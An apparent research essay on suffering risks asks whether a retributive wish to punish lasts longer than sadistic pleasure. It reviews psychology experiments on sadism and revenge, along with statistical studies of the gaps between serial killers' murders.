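# Does the wish to punish run out? Sadism and moralized punishment compared

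## The argument and its premises

A torturer who enjoys his work and an official who believes the prisoner deserves to suffer may do exactly the same things to the same man. The torturer acts from sadism, which means taking pleasure in another's suffering. The official acts from retribution, which means making someone suffer because he thinks they deserve it, whatever good or harm follows. Philosophers call what a person deserves for their actions "desert". A retributive punisher bases the punishment on desert rather than on its effects, such as deterring crime. Retribution is one kind of moralized punishment, which is any punishment that the punisher regards as right or obligatory, whether or not he enjoys it.

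The difference may hardly matter to the prisoner, but it could greatly affect how long the suffering lasts and how many people it reaches. It therefore interests people who study suffering risks, or s-risks, which are risks of suffering on a scale far beyond anything in history. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* sorts them by cause. Some would be side effects of other goals, some would arise without anyone's involvement, and some would be deliberate. The torturer and the official both belong in the deliberate category.

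Some writers on these worst cases think the official is the more dangerous of the two. David Althaus compares them briefly in his post *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*. Sadists may enjoy inflicting suffering, he writes, but it is "perhaps even more worrisome" that most fanatical ideologies call for excessive retribution. Their followers may believe that extreme suffering for wrongdoers is morally good, and may count most of humanity as wrongdoers. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* supports this view with historical and survey evidence, and C. S. Lewis had earlier made a similar point about tormentors with a clear conscience. No single text seems to state the whole argument, so the version below is a reconstruction. Some of its premises have better sources than others.

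1. Sadistic pleasure fades, or the sadist gets bored.
2. Strong sadists are few.
3. A duty to punish is not an appetite, so it has no point of fullness.
4. People can delegate the duty, and whoever carries it out need feel nothing.
5. Many people believe in such a duty, and institutions approve of it.
6. Moralized punishment can therefore grow with the punisher's power.

### The support for each premise

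The claim that sadistic pleasure fades has the least support in this literature. Neither Althaus nor *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* makes it. The latter makes a related claim, that most malevolent people have self-centred and opportunistic preferences, so others could probably buy them out through trade. But willingness to trade doesn't show that pleasure fades. A torturer might accept a bribe to stop even if torture never bored him, and a bored one might continue for lack of anything better to do. Evidence of escalation would damage the premise, since a sadist whose pleasure weakens could respond by looking for new victims or harsher methods. Boredom may even increase sadism, which would count against the argument. In *People behave more sadistically when they're bored*, Young (2022) reports that researchers concluded boredom plays a "crucial but overlooked" part in bringing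 out sadistic behaviour.

Premise 2, that strong sadists are few, has a more direct source in the Center on Long-Term Risk, which describes a preference for increasing suffering indiscriminately as rare among humans. How rare depends on the definition of sadism, since psychologists also use the term "everyday sadism" for milder conduct, such as sending flashing images to people with epilepsy or spoiling other people's online games to enjoy their frustration. Questionnaires make sadists harder to count, because a person who agrees that watching a fist-fight is exciting may enjoy the spectacle rather than the pain. A survey that made both distinctions and still found many strong sadists would refute the premise.

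The premise could also be true but give the argument little support. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that sadism correlates with narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a disposition to manipulate others), which suggests that people who want others to suffer may be unusually inclined to seek power and unusually good at getting it. If so, the relevant figure is the proportion of sadists among people in a position to act on a large scale, rather than in the general population.

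The classic statement of premise 3, that duty is never fully satisfied, comes from the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* quotes his remark that fanaticism "never sleeps: it is never glutted". His reason was that conscience, which restrains other motives, supports fanaticism. Bentham listed vengeance, along with avarice and lust, among the motives that meet some resistance, so his contrast separates the fanatic even from the ordinary avenger. The essay also supposes that most people would be content with a galaxy or two for their own use and would not care about galaxies beyond their reach, while someone with a moral view about how the universe ought to be has a reason to care about all of it.

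This argument is persuasive as an account of what a duty is, but less secure as a prediction about people who believe they have one. Officials get tired, anger cools, and a person may keep professing a principle long after losing the energy to apply it. If experiments showed that people who punish on principle want to punish less just after punishing, or that they relent when they see the suffering they have ordered, then the duty would work like an appetite in practice, whatever its logic.

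Delegation (premise 4) is easier to grant. An official can sign a warrant and leave others to carry it out. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes a long trend towards psychological distance from harm. People once had to kill in person, whereas the crew of the *Enola Gay* could drop the bomb but probably could not have killed the civilians of Hiroshima by hand. The essay extends the trend to advanced AI, which might make acting on a wish to punish as easy as answering a survey question. The premise would be doubtful if punishments stalled wherever subordinates lacked hatred or a taste for cruelty of their own. Delegation may also fail to separate sadism from moralized punishment. A sadist who needs to watch loses something by delegating, but one who is content to know that his enemies are in pain can delegate as easily as a judge can.

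Premise 5 is that the belief in a duty to punish is widespread. The Center on Long-Term Risk observes that people commonly think those who break fundamental moral or social norms deserve to suffer, beyond whatever rehabilitation or deterrence would require. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* agrees that most people's intuitions about punishment are at least partly retributive, but puts more emphasis on their limits. It says that most people want to punish a fairly small set of serious wrongdoers, and do not want the punishment to be extreme or permanent.

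That qualification weakens the argument considerably. Many people share the bounded motive, but the unbounded one, which could produce suffering on a vast scale, is characteristic of fanatics according to the same essay. A survey on eternal punishment suggests that the unbounded version is less rare than one might hope, though still a minority view. Institutions complicate the premise too, since a court that approves of punishment also fixes a sentence and hears appeals. Supporting the argument requires evidence that many people, or a few powerful institutions, endorse unlimited punishment.

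Premise 6, the last, draws on a reply Althaus wrote beneath his post, where he argues that the more technological power agents have, the more their intrinsic preferences (what they want for its own sake) determine what the universe will look like. A selfish ruler with no interest in anyone's pain might cause a lot of it by accident and could be persuaded to accept a deal that reduces it. A ruler who values the pain itself would use new means to produce more. But Althaus applies this to both sadism and retribution, since power magnifies whichever preference the powerful have. Premise 6 therefore distinguishes the official from the torturer only if the earlier premises have already shown that the official's wish lasts longer or has wider support. Evidence that regimes grew stronger without punishing more would count against the premise. The Center on Long-Term Risk itself lists general grounds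 for thinking s-risks very improbable, including the lack of direct empirical evidence and the fact that most intelligent agents have incentives to pursue other goals.

### Satiation, discharge and lack of targets

A wish to make people suffer can end in at least three ways, and the argument deals with only one of them.

Satiation is the fading of a desire because the person has satisfied it, as hunger fades after a meal. According to premise 3, a duty does not end this way. That seems true by definition, since becoming bored with a promise does not fulfil it. But satiated appetites come back. A torturer who has had enough on Monday may be keen again by Thursday, so premise 1 supports the argument only if sadistic pleasure fades for good or at least for long stretches.

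A duty to punish is discharged when the punisher has inflicted the deserved amount, just as a borrower's obligation ends when he repays the loan. An official who believes that a thief deserves five years in prison has a reason to release him after five years, because keeping him longer would be unjust by the official's own standard. Most retributive theories include this limit through proportionality, the rule that punishment must match the wrong and not exceed it. In this respect the official looks safer than the torturer, whose pleasure sets no such limit.

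A wish to punish can also lapse for lack of targets, when nobody whom the punisher regards as guilty remains unpunished. Together with discharge, this puts a ceiling on retribution that simple arithmetic can show. Suppose that *N* people have done wrong and that each deserves a finite amount of suffering, *d*. The total that the official thinks deserved is then

*T* = *N* × *d*.

If a thousand thieves deserve five years each, *T* is 5,000 years of imprisonment. A weak state that catches one thief in ten will inflict only 500 years. A stronger state will come closer to 5,000, so punishment grows with power up to that point. Beyond 5,000 years, additional power has no use by the official's own standards.

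Punishment can therefore keep growing only if *N* or *d* grows. New offenders may keep appearing, or the authorities may widen the definition of an offence. The deserved amount may rise, or may have been infinite from the start, as in doctrines of eternal damnation. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes a "purity spiral" that could increase both quantities, in which members of a movement compete to prove their commitment by proposing ever crueller punishments and by finding enemies among people who had counted as loyal. In such a movement, anyone who suggested execution instead of endless torture might look like a traitor. The essay presents this as speculation, modelled on the Terror in the French Revolution and Mao's Cultural Revolution.

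Premise 6 does not follow from premise 3 alone. Even though a duty cannot be an appetite, it could still require only limited punishment of a limited number of people. An argument for unlimited punishment also needs the claim that desert has no upper limit or that the supply of guilty people never runs out, and that claim has to come from evidence about how punishers behave.

### Whether sadism and retribution are separate motives

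The argument also assumes that one can tell the torturer from the official. Whether one can depends partly on how one defines sadism. Psychologists usually require pleasure, as Young does in defining sadism as "harming others for pleasure". Some writers on suffering risk prefer a broader definition, in which sadism is any intrinsic preference for more suffering, even one that applies only to people thought to deserve it. Their reason is that a man may want his enemy to suffer, work to bring it about and consider it fair when it happens, all without enjoying it, and the enemy's prospects depend on what the man wants rather than on what he enjoys.

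On this broader definition the official is a sadist, and the argument as stated fails. Premise 2 becomes false, because a great many people want some wrongdoers to suffer, and the two motives being contrasted become two kinds of sadism. But the problem is mostly one of wording. One can restate the premises to distinguish wanting suffering for pleasure from wanting it because it is deserved, and the narrower definition of sadism makes this distinction more easily.

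A person can also take pleasure in suffering without wanting it for its own sake. *Conscientious Sadism* (2021), a philosophy blog post, describes a hypothetical majority who enjoy tormenting an innocent person but regard the suffering as bad in itself. They would gladly have the same pleasure without a victim, so a convincing fake would satisfy them completely. It would not satisfy the retributive official, who wants the prisoner to actually suffer and would feel cheated to learn that the man had been acting. This may be a better reason to fear the official than anything to do with boredom, since technology could in principle provide a harmless substitute only for the pleasure-seekers.

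A more serious difficulty is that real punishers may have both motives at once, as critics of retributive theories have long suspected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Retributive Justice* reports the objection that our sense of what wrongdoers deserve merely reflects *ressentiment*, Nietzsche's word for a festering resentment. It quotes the legal philosopher Michael Moore, who lists cruelty and sadism among the ingredients of *ressentiment*. The essay *Retribution*, which belongs to the debates among retributivists, complains that people who support cruelty, and perhaps want more of it, have often co-opted the term "retribution". Althaus concedes in a footnote that malevolence and fanaticism may not be clearly separable, since fanatical ideologies may attract certain personalities and often have malevolent leaders.

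If the overlap is large, the argument's estimate of numbers would be wrong. Sadists would no longer be a small group separate from the many who punish on principle, because some of the many would be using principle as a pretext for enjoyment. There would also be less reason to expect the punishing to last. A man who punishes because he enjoys it, and who uses talk of justice only as permission, should stop when the enjoyment stops, so premise 3 does not describe him.

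The overlap could equally make matters worse. A person might start punishing because he enjoys it, come to believe that it is his duty, and continue because of that belief after the enjoyment has gone. Observers who saw only the punishments could not tell him from someone who had enjoyed punishing throughout. Testing whether a sense of duty alone can sustain punishment requires cases in which the punishers never enjoyed it, or stopped enjoying it but continued.

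## Sadistic pleasure in the laboratory and in serial murder

Psychologists have studied the torturer's motive more directly than the official's. They have asked people whether they enjoy hurting others, given them a chance to do it, and recorded how they felt. Their experiments bear on premise 1, that sadistic pleasure fades or the sadist gets bored, and their questionnaires are the main source for premise 2, that strong sadists are few. But the experiments are short, and the victims are usually insects or invented opponents. Researchers have had to study serial murderers to get a record of the same people's cruelty over many years.

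### Killing bugs and blasting noise

In *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism*, Buckels, Jones and Paulhus (2013) offered 71 psychology students a choice of four unpleasant jobs: killing bugs, helping the experimenter kill bugs, cleaning dirty toilets, or enduring the pain of ice water. Students who chose to kill bugs were given a modified coffee grinder and three live pill bugs in cups labelled Muffin, Ike and Tootsie. They had to drop the bugs into the grinder, force down the lid and grind them. The machine made a convincing crunch, but a hidden barrier kept the bugs away from the blades.

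About 27% of the students chose to kill, another 27% to help, 34% the toilets and 13% the ice water. Students who scored higher on a ten-item sadism questionnaire were more likely to choose killing. The odds roughly doubled with each standard deviation of sadism, after the researchers controlled for gender, fear of bugs and three related traits (narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy). This result is rather fragile, because it was no longer statistically significant when they left out gender and fear of bugs.

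The students rated their feelings afterwards. Among those high in sadism (one standard deviation above the group's average), students who killed bugs reported more pleasure than those who had chosen another job. Among those low in sadism, killing made no difference to reported pleasure. Students who killed more bugs also reported more pleasure. This is the closest the experiment comes to testing satiation, and there is no sign that killing the third bug was less enjoyable than killing the first. But nobody could kill more than three, the students rated their mood only once, and those who enjoyed killing may have killed more because they were enjoying it.

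In a second experiment, another 71 students played a reaction game against a fictitious opponent. The winner of each round could blast the loser with noise, but the opponent always set the noise to zero, so the students had nothing to retaliate for. Of the students who could deliver the blast at once, those high in sadism and those high in psychopathy chose harsher blasts. The more sadistic students also turned up the noise once they saw that the opponent would not fight back.

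The remaining students had to earn each blast by counting letters in a page of nonsense text. Sadism was the only one of the four traits clearly associated with doing this work, although the association fell short of the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.08) when the analysis included the other three. *Examining motivational profiles in the dark personality tetrad* offers some support from a different task, in which people with higher sadism scores needed a smaller reward before they would approach unpleasant images. Both results fit the idea of an appetite that people will give something up to satisfy. Buckels and colleagues go further and call sadism "self-sustaining", but the computer game had only eight rounds, too few to show how long the appetite lasts.

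### How sadists feel afterwards

In a larger project, *Sadism and Aggressive Behavior*, Chester, DeWall and Enjaian (2019) examined how people felt during and after aggressive acts. They ran eight studies with 2,255 participants in total. In some, participants chose how loud a noise to play into another person's headphones. In another, they decided how much hot sauce to feed someone who hated spicy food. Participants with stronger sadistic tendencies were more aggressive towards both innocent people and those who had provoked them, and they felt more pleasure during the act.

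The sadists' pleasure depended on what they believed about the victim. Chester describes one of the studies in an article for SPSP, a society of social psychologists. The researchers told half the participants that their noise had given the other person a painful migraine, and the other half that it had been slightly annoying. Sadists enjoyed themselves more than other people only if they thought they had caused real pain. If they thought they had failed, they enjoyed themselves less than the others. This supports the earlier suggestion that a convincing fake could satisfy someone who hurts people for pleasure. The students in the noise-blast game were also keen to blast their victim, although he wasn't real.

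Soon after the act, sadists reported more sadness and anger. The pleasure faded within minutes, which seems to support premise 1, but the desire may come back, as appetites do. Chester compares sadistic aggression to drinking. Just as some people treat a hangover with another drink, a sadist might deal with his bad mood by finding another victim. Mood ratings taken soon after the act can't test this conjecture, because they don't measure what sadists do next.

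Not all studies find a bad mood. Greitemeyer, Weiß and Heuberger (2018), in *Are everyday sadists specifically attracted to violent video games*, had 216 Austrian students play *Grand Theft Auto* for ten minutes. Some fought off the police in the game, and the rest competed in a triathlon. After the violent version, the more sadistic players were in a better mood than the others, even after accounting for their earlier mood. The two findings may differ because nobody suffers in a video game, or because the players had only just finished ten minutes of continuous play. Neither the players nor the noise-blasters showed that they had had enough.

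### What repetition does

*The Intrinsic Appeal of Evil* (Baumeister and Campbell, 1999) proposed an opponent-process model of sadism, which gives a reason to expect sadistic pleasure to grow with repetition. Opponent-process theories assume that the body tends to return emotion to a resting level. Any strong feeling therefore sets off an opposite one, which starts later and lasts longer. For example, a first parachute jump brings terror, followed by relief on the ground. With practice, the second reaction becomes faster and stronger and cancels more of the terror, so an experienced parachutist may feel little fear and a great deal of elation.

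Cruelty could work in the same way. Someone who hurts another person for the first time usually feels revulsion. His body counters it with a pleasant feeling that is too weak for him to notice much. With each repetition, the revulsion weakens a little and the pleasant feeling grows a little stronger, until it outweighs the revulsion and he starts to look forward to hurting people.

Some invented numbers illustrate the model. Suppose that the first time he hurts someone, revulsion reduces his pleasure by 10 units and the rebound adds 2, for a net loss of 8. By the twentieth time, revulsion takes away only 3 and the rebound adds 9, for a net gain of 6. The model therefore predicts that he will be cruel more often, whereas satiation would require the gain to shrink with repetition. He may also become more brutal, because the rebound is a reaction to shock, and once slapping no longer shocks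 him, he may need something worse to set it off.

The best experimental support comes from an earlier version of the bug-killing task, by Martens and colleagues, which Lobbestael, Slaoui and Gollwitzer (2023) describe in their review, *Sadism and Personality Disorders*. The experimenters told some participants to begin by grinding one bug and others five. Those who had to kill more at the start showed a more favourable change in their feelings. Since the experimenters set the number, the difference can't be due to eager participants choosing to kill more, though killing four extra bugs is very different from repeated torture. Greitemeyer and colleagues cite a study over a longer period, in which sadistic people went on to play more violent games, and playing violent games was followed by an increase in sadistic tendencies.

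Chester's findings don't fit the model neatly, because his sadists felt pleasure first and misery afterwards. Perhaps they had got past their revulsion long ago. But opponent-process theory also covers feelings that come in this order, as in its familiar explanation of drug addiction, where the unpleasant reaction that follows the pleasure grows with use. An addict may enjoy the drug less every year and still take more of it to relieve the after-effects. If sadism resembles addiction, the first half of premise 1 could be true, and the sadist's pleasure would fade over the years while his cruelty increased.

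### Boredom as a cause of cruelty

The other half of premise 1 is that the sadist gets bored. *Boredom found to be a factor in sadistic behavior* (Yirka, 2022) summarizes nine studies of boredom by Stefan Pfattheicher and colleagues at Aarhus University. The first four relied on self-reports. People who were more often bored admitted more often to harming others on purpose, and the researchers found similar links among soldiers who hurt their colleagues, people who provoked strangers online, and adults who abused children.

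Reports of this kind can't show that boredom caused the cruelty, so the team also ran experiments. In one, volunteers watched videos, some duller than others, and could push maggots through a coffee grinder as they watched. The grinder again did the maggots no harm. People watching the duller videos did most of the grinding. In two online experiments, participants could give money to another person or take it away, and bored participants were more likely to take it away.

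Premise 1 is about someone who is bored with cruelty, whereas the people in these studies were bored with something else and found relief in cruelty. Both effects could occur in the same person, and a sadist might tire of torture and take up something harmless. The studies make that look less likely, though, because a man who already knows he enjoys hurting people may do it again to relieve his boredom.

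Some of this cruelty may not be sadism, if sadism means pleasure in suffering. Baumeister and Campbell treat thrill-seeking to escape boredom as a separate source of violence, in which people often don't intend the harm. A volunteer who grinds a maggot during a dull video may only want to see the machine work. If so, boredom is a weaker cause of sadism than it appears from the headlines, but that is no reason to think cruelty is self-limiting.

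### How many people are strongly sadistic

According to Lobbestael and colleagues, around 7% of people in student samples report subclinical sadism, meaning enjoyment of cruelty that falls short of a disorder. They also cite estimates that 2% to 5% of people get sexual gratification from inflicting pain. These figures measure different things, because subclinical sadism need not be sexual, and someone who gets sexual gratification from inflicting pain on a willing partner may have no wish to harm anyone.

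Neither percentage corresponds to a medical diagnosis of a sadistic personality. In the late 1980s, American psychiatrists placed "sadistic personality disorder" in an appendix to their diagnostic manual as a candidate for later inclusion, then dropped it because it overlapped too much with antisocial and narcissistic personality disorders. Sexual sadism has remained a separate diagnosis. Researchers therefore treat everyday sadism as a matter of degree and choose their own cutoff for "high". The review reports the 7% figure but not the score at which a student counted as sadistic.

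The choice of cut-off alone could decide whether premise 2 holds. In an online study of 242 people, Greitemeyer and colleagues found an average sadism score of 1.77 on a scale from 1 to 5, with a standard deviation of 0.61. If scores followed a bell curve, about 16% of people would count as sadists with a cut-off one standard deviation above the average (2.38). That would fall to about 2% with a cut-off two standard deviations above it (2.99, about the middle of the scale), and to roughly one person in a thousand at three (3.60). These percentages are only illustrative, because real scores bunch near the bottom of the scale and trail off towards the top.

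The questionnaires have other weaknesses. People are reluctant to admit that they enjoy hurting others, so the reported figures are probably too low. But some scales seem to measure cruelty better than enjoyment. *Disentangling Counter‐Empathy* compared a common everyday-sadism scale with people's reactions to short descriptions of emotional harm. Scores on the scale correlated moderately with willingness to inflict such harm (0.37) but only weakly with good feelings about it (0.13). A survey based on a scale like this could therefore count as sadists many people who are willing to be cruel but get little pleasure from it.

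Researchers sometimes study sadism through psychopathy, which involves a lack of empathy, manipulation and antisocial behaviour. The number of psychopaths would be a poor guide to the number of sadists. Lobbestael and colleagues report a meta-analysis of 5,161 people, mostly male forensic patients, in which psychopathy rated in interviews correlated with sadism at only 0.24. In questionnaire studies of the general public, the correlation rises to 0.58. The difference is probably partly due to the measures, because clinicians in forensic studies often judge sadism from the details of a crime, such as torture, while questionnaires for the two traits may contain very similar items.

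On the strict definitions, strong sadists do seem to be a small minority, though 2% of eight billion people is still 160 million. The number may not be fixed. If the opponent-process model is right, most people never become sadists because their initial revulsion at violence stops them, and an institution that made them repeat violent acts could produce more sadists. People can also enjoy violence without having a sadistic personality. *Toward an Integrative Approach to the Study of Positive-Affect-Related Aggression* (Quansah and Gagnon, 2023) points out that even very nonviolent people can feel good after an aggressive act, for example in revenge, and that a soldier may feel elated after killing for his country.

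### The cooling-off period

The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) originally defined serial murder as three or more killings in separate places with an "emotional cooling off period" between them. The phrase suggests that the killer satisfies his desire, returns to ordinary life, and kills again when the desire comes back. This pattern would make serial murder the clearest case of satiation.

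Stefanska and Tehan (2021) complain in *After a storm comes a calm* that the FBI never properly defined the cooling-off period between murders. They gave 28 experts ten fictional cases, each with two sexual murders by the same man, and asked whether he had cooled off in between. Agreement was poor. When the experts thought he had cooled off, they tended to point to signs of his mental state, such as whether he had slept, and when they thought he hadn't, they pointed to continuing arousal. The current FBI definition drops the cooling-off period and requires only two or more victims in separate events, but researchers still use the term.

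Dates are easier to establish than emotions. Simkin and Roychowdhury (2012), in *Stochastic modeling of a serial killer*, studied Andrei Chikatilo, who murdered 53 people over twelve years. His murders came in bursts, with gaps that ranged from three days to 986. They explained the pattern with a model that they had first used for epileptic seizures:

1. Firing neurons cause other neurons to fire, and the total level of excitation in the killer's brain wanders up and down at random.
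2. When excitation has stayed above a certain threshold for a day, which gives him time to plan, he kills.
3. The murder has a "sedative effect", but it brings excitation down only as far as the threshold.
4. He kills again when excitation has once more risen above the threshold and stayed there long enough.

Because the murder leaves him at the threshold, a small upward drift is enough to start the process again. If excitation happens to drift a long way down, it may take years to return. The model therefore produces many short gaps and a few very long ones. For long gaps, the probability of a gap of *n* days is proportional to 1/*n*^1.5. Dividing this by the probability that the gap lasts at least *n* days gives the chance that he kills on day *n*, if he has not killed since day 0:

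*p*(*n*) = 1 / (2*n*).

In the model, the chance of another murder is 5% on day 10 after the last one, 0.5% on day 100 and 0.05% on day 1,000. Hunger follows the opposite pattern, since people are least likely to eat just after a meal and become more likely to as time passes. Chikatilo's record roughly matches the model. He was unusually likely to kill soon after a murder and unusually unlikely to after a long gap.

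The statistician Cosma Shalizi called the paper "idiotic". In *Can't seem to face up to the facts* (2012), he fitted the gaps between Chikatilo's murders with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the gaps follow a bell curve. He found that it made the data about 33,000 times more likely than did the power law that the model implies. *Statistical study of time intervals between murders for serial killers* (Simkin and Roychowdhury, 2018) replies that he should not have fitted the power law to the short gaps, during which a killer may want to kill but lack a safe opportunity.

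The dispute matters here because the two curves differ over the first days after a murder. With a log-normal distribution, the chance of another murder starts close to zero, rises to a peak and then declines. That would be consistent with brief satiation, or with the killer lying low for a few days. Later, the chance of another murder falls under both curves as the gap gets longer. The researchers had only the dates, so neither curve is evidence about neurons.

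The 2018 paper extends the analysis to 2,837 gaps between the murders of 1,012 American serial killers. The table groups its figures into four ranges and separately shows the 34 killers who killed on at least ten different dates.

| Gap between murders | All 1,012 killers | 34 most prolific killers |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 16 days | 26% | 32% |
| 17 to 128 days | 32% | 43% |
| 129 to 1,024 days | 26% | 20% |
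| More than 1,024 days | 16% | 5% |

Simkin and Roychowdhury found no typical cooling-off time in this range. The longest gap was over 46 years. Individual killers could also change pace. Charles Cullen, a nurse, killed three people between 31 May and 24 June 1996, but only five in the five years from that July, all at least 200 days apart.

These figures may not reflect a single psychology. If some killers always strike again quickly and others always wait for years, combining them will produce a smooth curve even if each killer has a regular rhythm. The database also includes killers with varied motives, and many may have taken no pleasure in suffering. Stefanska and Tehan note that the records of each killer's crimes are probably incomplete. An undiscovered murder turns two short gaps into one long one, so some of the apparent restraint may be due to missing records.

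### Pauses and lifetime totals

Even a real cooling-off period would only limit how often someone kills. Suppose that a killer loses all interest for *s* days after each attack, kills *k* people each time, and remains active for *L* days. The most people he can kill is about

*M* = *k* × *L* / *s*.

With one victim at a time and a pause of 30 days, he could kill about 12 people a year and nearly 500 in forty years. Yang Xinhai, another of the killers in the 2012 paper, murdered up to five people at once. Five victims each time would raise the forty-year maximum to over 2,400. The pause slows him down, but the total keeps rising for as long as he lives and stays free, in proportion to the number of people he can reach each time. It would level off only if his pauses kept getting longer or he lost the desire for good.

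Most known serial killers have far lower totals than this. Of the 1,012 Americans, almost four in five had killed on no more than four dates, and only 45 had killed on nine or more. Most of them may have stopped because they were caught, rather than because they had had enough. *Estimating the number of serial killers that were never caught* (Simkin and Roychowdhury, 2021) models a killer who goes on until he makes a blunder. If his chance of avoiding a blunder in each murder is *r*, he will commit 1/(1 − *r*) murders on average, including the one that gives him away. A careless killer with *r* = 0.5 averages two victims, and a careful one with *r* = 0.9 averages ten, even if both want to kill equally badly. When *r* varies from killer to killer, the model reproduces the real pattern of many low totals and a few very high ones.

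So satiation isn't needed to explain why most totals are low, but the model doesn't rule it out, because it assumes that killers never lose interest. Long gaps between murders are also ambiguous. Lonnie Franklin, whom the press called the "Grim Sleeper", had no known murders between 1989 and 2002 and then killed again. If he had died in 2001, he would have looked like a man who had lost the desire to kill. Others may have lost it. A killer who stopped for good after two murders, while he was still free and able to continue, would be the best evidence for premise 1, but he would also have had fewer chances to make a mistake that would put him in the database.

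## Experiments on revenge and on punishment by bystanders

Unlike the serial killers, someone who punishes an offence could stop once the offender has received the punishment he deserves. Premise 3, that a duty to punish has no point of fullness, would look weak if people lost the wish to punish an offender once they had punished him. Psychologists have tested this mainly with revenge, in which the victim punishes. They have also studied third-party punishment, in which an unharmed bystander punishes. Bystanders are closer to the official who acts from duty, since they have no injury of their own to avenge, but the most detailed records of how punishers feel afterwards come from victims.

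### A rigged game with a free rider

Carlsmith, Wilson and Gilbert (2008), in *The Paradoxical Consequences of Revenge*, set up a group game that one player was certain to spoil. Forty-eight students played at separate computers, apparently in groups of four. Each began with a dollar, which they could keep or invest in a common fund. After every round, the researchers added 40% to the fund and divided it equally among the four players, whether or not they had paid in. If all four invested, each would get back $1.40. A player who kept the dollar while the other three invested would finish with $2.05 and leave them with $1.05 each.

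Software played the other three parts. Two of the simulated players cooperated as long as others did. The third urged everyone to cooperate, invested fifty cents, and then contributed nothing for the rest of the game. After eight rounds, this free rider had earned $5.59 on average, while the students had earned $2.51.

The researchers randomly assigned the students to three groups. Punishers could anonymously fine any other player, paying five cents for every fifteen they took away. Non-punishers heard nothing about fines. Forecasters read the rules for fining but only imagined using them, and predicted how they would feel. Each group had 15 students after the researchers excluded three who didn't cooperate.

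Fourteen of the 15 punishers fined the free rider, and nobody fined a cooperative player. They spent 51 cents on average, about a fifth of their earnings, to take $1.53 from the free rider. On a mood scale from 1 to 7, the punishers averaged 3.52 and the non-punishers 4.79. The forecasters had predicted an average of 4.53, expecting to feel much better than the punishers did. Yet every punisher believed they would have felt worse without the chance to punish.

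The punishers also kept thinking about the free rider. Just after the game, both groups were thinking about her to a similar degree (6.07 for punishers and 5.73 for non-punishers, again out of 7). After the students had spent ten minutes describing a typical day, the rating had fallen to 2.67 for non-punishers but only to 4.33 for punishers. The punishers' low mood and their dwelling on her seemed to prolong each other, although neither effect quite reached statistical significance.

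The students rated how "vengeful" they felt on the mood questionnaire, and this item is directly relevant to premise 3. The punishers scored about two points higher than the non-punishers, the widest gap on any item. If revenge satisfied people as a meal does, the punishers should have felt less vengeful.

There are other possible explanations for the gap. The non-punishers had never heard of fines, so the offer of revenge may itself have stirred up the punishers' wish for it. The fines were also small compared with the offence. After an average fine, the free rider still had about $4.06 and the punisher $2.00. Making their earnings equal would have cost the punisher about $1.54, three times what the punishers spent, so they may have felt bad because she had gone largely unpunished. Students who fined her more tended to feel worse, which counts against this second explanation, but perhaps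 the angriest students imposed the largest fines.

In a second experiment, 98 students read about the game and imagined playing it. They expected a mood of 2.36 if nobody punished the free rider, 4.33 if they fined her themselves and 4.76 if another player did. Their predictions were furthest from the moods in the real game when nobody punished her, because the real players felt much better than the students expected. People may therefore seek revenge partly because they overestimate how bad they would feel without it.

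The third experiment, with 75 students, separated punishing from watching. The researchers told the players that one of them had been picked at random to decide on fines. Some students learned that they had been picked, and others learned that a different cooperative player had been picked and had fined the free rider $1.65. Of the 15 students who could punish, 11 did, at an average cost of 43 cents. All the scores below run from 1 to 7.

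| What the student did | Mood | Mood forecasters predicted | Thinking about the free rider after ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the power to fine her | 3.74 | 4.43 | 4.20 |
| Saw another player fine her | 4.33 | 4.39 | 3.57 |
| Played without fines | 4.58 | no forecast | 2.50 |

Students who watched someone else punish felt about as well as those who played without fines, and better than those who had to punish. This supports premise 4, on delegation. If carrying out a punishment is unpleasant, an official who leaves it to others avoids a discomfort that might have deterred him. But the fine didn't make the watchers feel better either, so they had no obvious emotional reason to want another.

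None of the three experiments gave the punishers a second chance to punish. Carlsmith and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Brad Bushman that comes closer. Bushman let students hit a punching bag after another student had insulted their work, then let them blast that student with noise. The students who had hit the bag were more aggressive afterwards. Venting did not use up their anger, but hitting a bag could not have paid back the student who insulted them.

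### Anger after justice has been done

A person can stay angry about a crime and still consider it settled. In *Rage and reason*, Goldberg, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) tested whether anger at one offender makes people harsher towards others, and whether punishing that offender prevents this effect. They told 133 students to expect two unrelated studies. In the first, three groups watched a film scene of a man beating up a helpless teenager. One group had heard beforehand that the man was caught and properly punished, another that he escaped punishment on a technicality, and the third had heard nothing about his fate. A fourth group did not watch the film.

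In the supposed second study, the students judged four people whose carelessness or dishonesty had harmed someone. One was a valet who parked a car with a faulty brake at the top of a hill. Another was a foreman who left a safety guard loose until the end of the day, and a worker lost two fingers as a result.

The three groups who saw the film were equally angry, but only one group's anger carried over to the valet and the others. Differences in anger accounted for 51% of the variation in harshness among students who believed that the attacker had escaped punishment, but 3% among those who believed that he had been punished. Knowing that he had escaped also seemed to make students less discriminating. Once the researchers controlled for anger, the severity these students recommended no longer clearly depended on whether the careless person had meant any harm.

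This looks like discharge without satiation. Students who heard that the attacker had been punished were still angry, but their anger no longer affected how they treated other people. The punishment had this effect even though someone else carried it out.

The students who knew nothing of the attacker's fate make that reading less certain. Their anger didn't carry over either, accounting for just 1% of the variation in harshness. It may be that hearing an offender escaped makes angry people harsher, while hearing he was punished does nothing to stop this. The finding also concerns the link between anger and harshness, not harshness overall. The few students in the escape group whom the film left unmoved were, if anything, rather lenient. Goldberg and colleagues didn't ask whether anyone wanted the attacker himself to suffer more.

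Even so, the result suggests how the number of targets could grow. People who know of one unpunished offender may judge other people more harshly and care less about whether those people intended harm. Some offenders escape punishment in every large society, so if the effect outlasts an experiment of an hour or so, people there might always have a grievance of this kind.

### What satisfies an avenger

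Mario Gollwitzer and his colleagues have compared two hypotheses about when revenge feels complete. According to the comparative suffering hypothesis, victims are content once the offender has suffered as they did, whatever the cause. In-Mind's *When does revenge taste sweet?* gives the example of enjoying it when a scheming colleague's trousers rip during a presentation. According to the understanding hypothesis, the offender must also understand that he is suffering because of what he did.

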